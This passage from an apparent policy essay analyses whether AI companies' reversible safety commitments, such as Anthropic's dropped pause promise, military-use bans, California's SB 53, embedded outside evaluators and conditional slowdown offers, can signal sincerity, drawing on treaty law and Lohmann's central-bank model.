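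That condition causes trouble for Anthropic. Karnofsky says he expected such policies to change fundamentally, as his earlier projects had, and would never have agreed that only the details would change. Yet the 2023 policy told readers to expect mostly incremental changes. He wasn't at Anthropic then, so he isn't responsible for that sentence. But if the people who wrote it shared his expectation, they knew readers would take the policy as firmer than it was. If they didn't share it, they made an honest mistake about a new kind of rule, which is much easier to forgive.

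Treaty law has a sensible rule for agreements that were defective from the start. Under Article 69 of the Vienna Convention, if states have acted in reliance on a void treaty, each can require the others to restore, as far as possible, the position that would have existed without those acts. A company can rarely undo the benefits it got from a mistaken promise, such as a recruit's work or a delayed law. The closest it can come is to replace the mistaken restraint with something that costs it about as much. If it admits the mistake but keeps everything it gained from the promise, it has corrected only the part that was costing it money.

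### Reasons that are both true and convenient

A company's stated reason for a reversal can be true even when the reversal is profitable, although critics often treat the profit as proof that the reason was false. The company itself may not know whether it was moved by the reason or the profit. Holton observes that people who give in to a desire often convince themselves at the same time that they have no good reason to resist.

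One way to tell a justified update from an abandonment is to check whether the company followed its stated reason when doing so was inconvenient. Google argued in 2025 that AI had become a general-purpose technology. Such a technology is harder for a supplier to supervise, which is also a good reason to insist on strict terms where supervision is hardest. But Google accepted loose terms when the Pentagon wanted Gemini on classified networks. OpenAI said it had rewritten its usage policy for clarity, but then declined to say clearly whether the policy still ruled out all military use.

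Anthropic does better on this check. In May 2025, it adopted stricter safeguards against biological weapons because of the same ambiguous test results that it later cited against its old promise. So it had once acted on this reason when doing so was to its disadvantage. But it could manage those safeguards, whereas the ones for the higher thresholds might have stopped its work for years. It became more willing to accept ambiguity when caution became a greater burden, so that burden probably had a lot to do with the change.

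Timing can also help distinguish an update from an abandonment. A company that changes course because of new information should do so soon after the information arrives. Karnofsky says that neither weak political support nor any sudden rise in risk prompted the revision, and that he would have liked it to happen much faster. He had been pressing for it for a year, which makes a last-minute excuse unlikely. But Anthropic's leaders also saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within about two years, so the company was reconsidering its promise when keeping it might soon require sacrifices.

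### Rivalry that proved stronger than expected

Competition is the main reason in most of the companies' explanations. The companies can hardly say they didn't foresee it, so their best argument is that it turned out much stronger than they expected.

The court in Hungary's case was strict about this and rejected changes that were not "completely unforeseen". Holton is more lenient toward people who meet a desire far stronger than they had imagined, but his example was a pointless resolution about drinking water. A promise to avoid a catastrophe deserves more persistence. An insurer that covers a house against floods must pay even if the water rises higher than it expected, unless the policy sets a limit. A company could set a similar limit, for example by promising to pause for up to six months whatever its rivals do. Anthropic set no such limit in 2023, and its first exception covered only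 an extreme emergency.

Stronger competition can also make a restraint less effective or more costly, but only the loss of effectiveness supports a justified update. If a company's rivals become more careless but win no more customers, a pause by that company alone may achieve less at no greater cost. If the rivals stay just as careful but grow faster, the pause achieves as much as before but costs more.

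The evidence that Anthropic's promise became more expensive to keep is stronger than the evidence that its rivals became more careless. By 2026 its main rivals had safety frameworks, which they had lacked when Anthropic made the promise. Several had since loosened them, but these rivals were still not obviously more careless than in 2023. They were, however, closer behind and had more money at stake. Anthropic can fairly answer that its rivals' models had also become more dangerous, so the same carelessness did more harm. But its own models had become more dangerous too, which made its promise more important.

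A company also has a weaker excuse if it helped create the competition. Article 62 is narrower, because it removes the excuse only when the change results from a breach of an obligation. Anthropic's strong models plainly added to the race, but whether it broke an obligation by building them depends on what its leaders had told people about not advancing the frontier. That old dispute therefore affects how far Anthropic can now cite competition as an excuse.

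### Tests that are cheap to pass

An insincere company that knew about these tests could pass some of them with little effort. It can announce a change in a blog post, although it may face some public anger. It can include generous revision terms in its first version and follow them exactly. It can also avoid recording which problems it foresees, though this won't help if someone else has published a warning, as METR did.

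New information about a restraint's purpose is only a little harder to manufacture. A large company can nearly always find a study or an expert that supports the conclusion it wants. Such a justification becomes hard to fake if outsiders can examine the evidence and publish their disagreement, so an explanation that METR or a similar group has checked deserves much more weight than the company's own summary.

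The remaining two tests are harder to fake because they involve spending money. But a company can exaggerate how much it spends on a restraint's replacement, particularly by counting work it had already planned. It can also start with a lax rule and later tighten it to match what it was doing anyway. Observers should give credit for a tighter rule only if the company had to stop doing something profitable, as Anthropic did when it cut off customers linked to China's ruling party.

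Tests that are easy to pass are still useful, because failing one is more informative than passing it. Nearly any company can easily record in a changelog that it has removed a ban, so doing this shows very little about its motives. OpenAI didn't record its removal of a ban in January 2024. The effort required was too small to explain the omission, though carelessness might.

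## Whether a reversible restraint can signal sincerity

How a restraint ended matters only if the restraint was evidence of something to begin with. Skeptics deny this of any restraint that a company can undo. Their argument has four premises:

1. An insincere company can announce the same restraint as a sincere one, in the same words.
2. Much of the benefit, such as recruits, investment and patient legislators, arrives soon after the announcement.
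3. The large cost arrives later, if it arrives at all.
4. The company can drop the restraint before then and lose little by doing so.

If all four are true, an insincere company has as much reason to adopt the restraint as a sincere one, so observers learn nothing about a company's sincerity from seeing it. The imaginary company that kept a restraint for six months and left with a profit had planned to do so.

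Patell and Guest also describe an aggressive state that behaves well until it is powerful enough not to. They identify a further difficulty, the "power shift problem", in which a penalty that would deter the state today is trivial to it later. Penalties on fast-growing companies have the same problem. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion within months, so a $1 billion penalty would have shrunk from 7% of its revenue to 2%.

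The conclusion follows from the premises, but it covers only the announcement. Observers can still learn from what the company does afterward. The premises can also fail, either because the restraint hurts the company early or because dropping it would be expensive. Patell and Guest don't think restraint is hopeless, since observers rarely need certainty. A government that fears a rival may need only a little more reassurance, and only until the balance of power changes. Someone choosing between job offers from two AI companies needs even less, just a reason to think one is likelier to keep its word for the next few years.

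### Costs the company has already paid

A company that has already paid heavily for a restraint did not abandon it before it became expensive. The payment is evidence of sincerity if the company could not recover the money, if it expected the restraint to cost more than the resulting trust was worth, and if outsiders can check how much it paid.

Patell and Guest's work suggests a further condition. In their model, an aggressive state gains more from reassuring its rivals than a restrained state does, because only the aggressive state plans to exploit their trust. It will therefore match any up-front sacrifice. For a company, this means that past spending is poor evidence of sincerity if trust mainly brings freedom to act later, for instance because legislators have agreed to leave the industry alone. Past spending is better evidence if trust mainly brings in customers and staff, who are worth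 about the same to a sincere company as to an insincere one.

Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse meet these conditions fairly well. The company put a lot of work into them and did not recover that work when it dropped its promise to pause. But this shows only that Anthropic was willing to make a sacrifice of about that size, and it is weak evidence about whether the company would make one ten times as large.

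### A penalty for leaving

An insincere company can't count on dropping a restraint easily if others would punish it for doing so. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, asks why a government that created a central bank by passing a law doesn't abolish it the same way. She answers that voters, investors and wage negotiators are watching and will punish the government if it does.

She compares a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who say yes in front of a priest and their relatives. The man and woman at dinner can later disagree about whether anyone promised anything, but the married couple can't. Anthropic's spoken assurances about not advancing the frontier were like the dinner, and its published policy was like the wedding. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Habryka draws much the same contrast, saying that the evidence for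 the earlier assurances is largely private but that for the policy "we have great receipts".

Even with good records, the penalty for dropping a restraint has to exceed the temptation to drop it at that moment, and somebody has to want to impose the penalty. Many people were angry when Anthropic dropped its promise, but its revenue then more than tripled, so any business it lost was small compared with its growth.

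The penalty also has to fall on the people who decide. In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, Obstfeld (1991) argues that a cost society bears when a government abandons a fixed exchange rate won't by itself make the policymaker follow the best rule. Similarly, shareholders pay for a company's fine, and the executives who broke the rule may hardly notice it.

Companies can also respond to penalties by promising less. Mowshowitz complains that Karnofsky treats the anger over Anthropic's change as another reason to avoid firm commitments, when that anger was supposed to enforce them.

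### Staying when it was easy to go

Even if observers gave a company no credit for announcing a restraint, they can give it some for keeping the restraint when it had a good opportunity to drop it. This is evidence of sincerity only if dropping the restraint was tempting and carried little penalty, observers could see the temptation, and the company wasn't waiting for a better opportunity.

Google's and OpenAI's military bans mostly don't meet these conditions, since Google's staff would have punished a reversal during much of its ban and OpenAI had few military sales to gain. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the strongest example, because the company had an offer and faced a deadline and a threat, and a competitor accepted similar terms the next day.

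Mowshowitz similarly has more hope for a lab that takes a stand now than for one that says it will later.

### Do companies always renege?

In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim. As far as he can recall, every time an AI company promises to do something safe and expensive later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due". His one exception is Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had promised an ethics board. Yudkowsky says Google then broke its promises about the board.

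Several of the cases fit. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it had to sacrifice anything for a pause, and OpenAI dropped its military ban before it had a large contract to refuse. Google fits less well, because it kept its ban for nearly seven years at some sacrifice and dropped it when keeping it meant giving up more.

Other cases don't fit. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would build stronger safeguards when its models became more dangerous, and in 2025 it did, although it narrowed the security standard just beforehand. It also kept its two limits on military use when doing so suddenly became very expensive. OpenAI's partial halt over Astra is a weaker exception, because the company judged for itself whether it had done enough and the Hugging Face break-in had given it other reasons to act.

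"Every time" is therefore wrong, but no company in these cases kept an earlier promise when doing so meant falling behind its competitors for more than a few weeks. Anthropic gave up customers when it refused the Pentagon, but it didn't have to slow down.

The newest evidence on that kind of sacrifice is from November 30, 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model, the first and broadest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Yudkowsky was talking about promises to act later, so this doesn't refute him. But Anthropic is giving up speed now by delaying, and insincere companies have less reason to do that. To confirm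 that Anthropic gave up speed, outsiders would need to know whether it could really have started in November.

### Lohmann's model

A restraint is credible only if the company would lose something by dropping it, but a restraint it can never drop may do great harm in an emergency. Economists know this problem from monetary policy. A government wants low inflation, but once workers have agreed on their wages, it is tempted to create surprise inflation to raise employment. Workers expect this and ask for higher wages in advance, so inflation rises but employment doesn't. The government can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but that banker will do too little in a deep recession.

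In Lohmann's 1992 model, the government can overrule the central banker but incurs a fixed penalty for doing so. In normal times, the penalty is greater than anything the government would gain, so it leaves the banker alone. In an extreme crisis, the government would accept the penalty, and the banker, knowing this, gives way just far enough to avoid being overruled. The country gets low inflation most of the time and a flexible response in extreme crises, and in the model the government never incurs the penalty.

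For an AI company, the restraint corresponds to the banker, and the fixed cost is whatever the company loses by setting the restraint aside. Unlike the banker, a written rule can't give way on its own, so the company has to set it aside in an emergency and take that loss.

In this example, a restraint produces a public benefit of 40 in each year that it holds. Keeping it costs the company 5 in an ordinary year, 30 in a hard year and 600 in an emergency, such as when the restraint would block an urgent security fix. Of all years, 60% are ordinary, 35% are hard and 5% are emergencies. An insincere company sets the restraint aside for the year whenever keeping it would cost more than the penalty. The last column shows the public benefit minus the company's costs, including penalties.

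| Penalty for setting it aside | When an insincere company keeps it | Average yearly cost to that company | Average yearly net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Ordinary years | 7 | 17 |
| 50 | Ordinary and hard years | 16 | 22 |
| No exit at any price | Always | 43.5 | −3.5 |

A penalty of 50 works best here because the company pays it only in an emergency. If the company cannot exit at all, the public still gains 40 a year, but the company loses so much in the rare emergencies that the total is negative.

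The penalty also affects what observers learn when a company adopts the restraint. If the resulting trust is worth 12 a year, an insincere company will accept a penalty of 10, which makes the restraint cost it an average of 7 a year, but not a penalty of 50, which raises that average to 16. Accepting the larger penalty is therefore good evidence that a company is sincere.

A heavy penalty for dropping a restraint makes the restraint more dependable, but it also makes a company's compliance weaker evidence of sincerity. Suppose a sincere company values the restraint's purpose at 25 a year. If the penalty is 10, that company keeps the restraint in a hard year and an insincere one doesn't, so observers can tell them apart. If the penalty is 50, both keep it, and observers can't tell whether a company cares about the purpose or fears the penalty.

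### Where the model is too neat

In *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, Mihov and Sibert (2002) object that Lohmann's results depend on a government that can choose exactly how much its central banker dislikes inflation and how large the penalty is for overriding the banker. No government can do this, nor can an AI company choose exactly how angry the public will be if it reverses a restraint.

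They also point out that nobody can define an emergency precisely. British law lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government could often claim that such circumstances exist. Competitor clauses have the same weakness when the company that benefits from the exit also decides whether a rival has been careless enough to trigger it.

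Obstfeld found that a fixed political penalty for devaluing a currency can fail to limit devaluations to severe shocks. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, unemployment rises, and devaluing becomes more attractive to the government. The same penalty can therefore leave a currency stable or permanently shaky, depending on what people expect. Something similar could happen to a promise to pause. If investors expect a company to break the promise, they won't set money aside for a long pause, and the pause becomes harder to afford. The penalty for breaking the promise may therefore need to be larger for a company that people don't trust.

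### Who can undo it, and at what price

By 2026, AI companies were subject to several arrangements that made reversing a safety restraint more difficult or more visible. One was SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The arrangements differ a lot in who can end them.

| Arrangement | Who can undo it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Framework under SB 53 | The company, by rewriting it | Publishing the change with a reason; up to $1 million per violation for ignoring the current text |
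| Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring | OpenAI, against likely opposition from two states | A possible legal fight |
| Access for outside evaluators | The company, by ending or narrowing it | Suspicion, if people notice |
| Offer to slow down if rivals do | The company, at any time before rivals accept | Almost nothing |

A $1 million fine under SB 53 is tiny for these companies. Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion, so it earns that much in about 26 minutes. The duty to publish changes is more useful because it makes a silent edit like OpenAI's in January 2024 illegal for anything in the framework.

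Anthropic endorsed the law, but just before it took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy. It defines levels of risk but doesn't tie them to binding safeguards. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic could change without legal consequences and did change two months later.

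If every detail of a company's policy becomes a legal duty, its lawyers have an innocent reason to want fewer details, because a small mistake such as finishing a test three days late becomes a violation. But the fine is too small to explain this much caution, so Anthropic must have been worried about something else, perhaps lawsuits, the embarrassment of breaking a law it had supported, or losing the freedom to revise its policy. In that case, legal force would have made its promises more credible, and the company chose to do without it.

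Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Gallagher cites, thinks SB 53 is stronger for not prescribing safeguards, since the technology changes too fast for legislators. Gallagher replies that companies shouldn't write the rules either, and points to American accounting standards, which a private board of experts writes under the oversight of a federal regulator. Nothing comparable exists for AI. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, so Congress, as well as the companies, could undo SB 53.

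OpenAI's restructuring conditions are harder to escape. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated mission, controlled by its original nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have opposed the change, set conditions for allowing it. In decisions about safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit can block a model's release. OpenAI must also notify Delaware's attorney general before significantly changing its governance.

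OpenAI can't remove these conditions by editing a web page, so they are a better reason to expect restraint than most of its policies are. But they are weak evidence of what its leaders want. The company needed the restructuring to raise money, and an insincere company in that position would have agreed to them too. The conditions also depend on directors who are willing to use their powers, and at the time nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the corporation's board.

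### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators usually can't stop a release, but they can make it harder for a company to abandon a restraint unnoticed. This matters because people can't punish a reversal they don't know about.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow down the improvement of AI models. The first of his three proposed steps was to embed outside evaluators (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organizations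 publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These powers are reasonable in principle, since an evaluator's report could give away trade secrets or help attackers. Brundage had suggested that neutral auditors could confirm a company's claims without publishing all of the evidence. Readers then have to trust the auditor, and a company that can redact partly controls how much they must take on trust. Anthropic, for example, heavily redacted METR's November assessment, though the public still saw METR's unflattering conclusion.

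Giving evaluators access is stronger evidence of sincerity than a promise lasting the same length of time, because a company that expects to break its rules has good reason to keep witnesses out. The evidence would be stronger still if the company couldn't end the access. An evaluator who depends on the company for access may hesitate to publish something that would annoy it.

### Offers to slow down if others do

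In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to SmarterX, the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which they might all be better off going slower but any company that slowed down alone would lose out.

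A conditional offer is a sensible response to a prisoner's dilemma. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, recommends that a lab make one whenever a measure would work if every lab took it but would be burdensome and ineffective if only one did. The lab would commit to the measure if assured that the others will join, and would explain how they could give that assurance.

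A company risks little by offering to slow down if every rival does the same, so the offer is weak evidence of sincerity when the rivals are unlikely to agree. If slowing down would cost the company $10 billion and it sees a 2% chance that every rival will agree, the expected cost of the offer is $200 million, and less if the company can back out during the talks. An insincere company that is confident of a refusal can therefore offer very generous terms. The offer is better evidence when acceptance is more likely and the terms are more precise.

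It also matters who would gain from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for one in September, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A company might like everyone to slow down while it is ahead. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably, but their companies could have gained from slowing Anthropic. None of this makes a slowdown a bad idea. If every company can check what the others are doing, an agreement may hold even if they all signed it for selfish reasons.

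A lab's sincerity is hard to check. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two labs that each have private evidence of danger and must decide whether to share it. Each may suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow it down. In the model, a lab's warning is most credible when its rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. If a lab discloses only the most alarming evidence, its rival may stop trusting what it shares.

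OpenAI's November proposal at least includes something to measure. Pachocki suggested limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would need safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered within days, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

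An argument about how to measure a limit is a better sign than general agreement that someone should slow down, because the companies would need to settle the measure before any limit could work. Until they do, the proposal doesn't require OpenAI to give up anything. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) combined principles for legislation with steps that Anthropic is taking alone, including a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait is short, but Anthropic accepts it whether or not other companies do the same.

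Some employees want more than offers to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). He gave up his job when he said this, a sacrifice that a company doesn't make when it offers to slow down if its rivals do too.

### Why not make restraints permanent?

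If restraints are unconvincing because they are easy to reverse, a company could try to make them irreversible. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. Their examples include AI systems that reliably refuse to help attack another country, whoever asks. Nobody knows how to build such a system, and outsiders would struggle to verify that the developer didn't have another model that would help. Deleting a dangerous model is not a permanent restraint either, because the company can usually train another.

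A permanent restraint would also be dangerous if it were wrong. If OpenAI had bound itself in 2019 never to release a text generator as capable as GPT-2, the rule would have reflected sincere fears, but it would have kept every version of ChatGPT off the market because of a danger that turned out to be small. Patell and Guest warn that a technology for locking principles into AI systems could lock in foolish or malicious ones as firmly as good ones.

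Employees at Anthropic make a similar case from experience. Karnofsky argues that companies don't yet know enough to choose binding rules wisely. Drake Thomas found it extremely hard to set precise thresholds years ahead, and sees one advantage in having tried them as voluntary policy, which is that they won't have become law if they turn out to be a bad idea. Mowshowitz remarks that everyone who would rather not be bound says this sort of thing. The GPT-2 example suggests that the argument is true, though he is right that it is convenient.

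Companies sometimes use this argument against permanent rules as if it applied to any rule that is hard to abandon. Lohmann's work offers a middle course. She borrows the German engineering term *Sollbruchstelle*, a part designed to break first under stress so that the rest of the machine survives and the repair is cheap. The gold standard had no such part, and countries suffered badly when it collapsed. Germany's central banking system, by contrast, went through major changes in 1957 and 1992 without disrupting the economy.

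A safety policy could likewise make testing thresholds easy to revise, since they are the part most likely to be wrong, and make the company's duty to stop when safeguards fail much harder to remove. Anthropic revised its tests and thresholds several times, but in 2026 it also removed the general duty to pause.

Someone would still have to decide which departures from a restraint to forgive. Germany's central bank regularly missed its targets for the money supply, explained why to the specialists who followed it, and kept its reputation. Voters could have done the bank far more damage, but most didn't know the targets existed. Lohmann concludes that a good institution needs several audiences, because the experts who can recognize a justified exception can't punish much, and the public, which can punish severely, can't easily tell one exception from another.

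AI companies have the same two audiences. METR might be able to judge whether a company had a good reason to set aside a restraint, but it can't fine anyone. A state attorney general can sue a company but may not understand the tests. A law could combine the two by letting a company set aside a restraint without penalty if an independent evaluator agreed that the restraint no longer served its purpose, and heavily penalizing the company if the evaluator disagreed.
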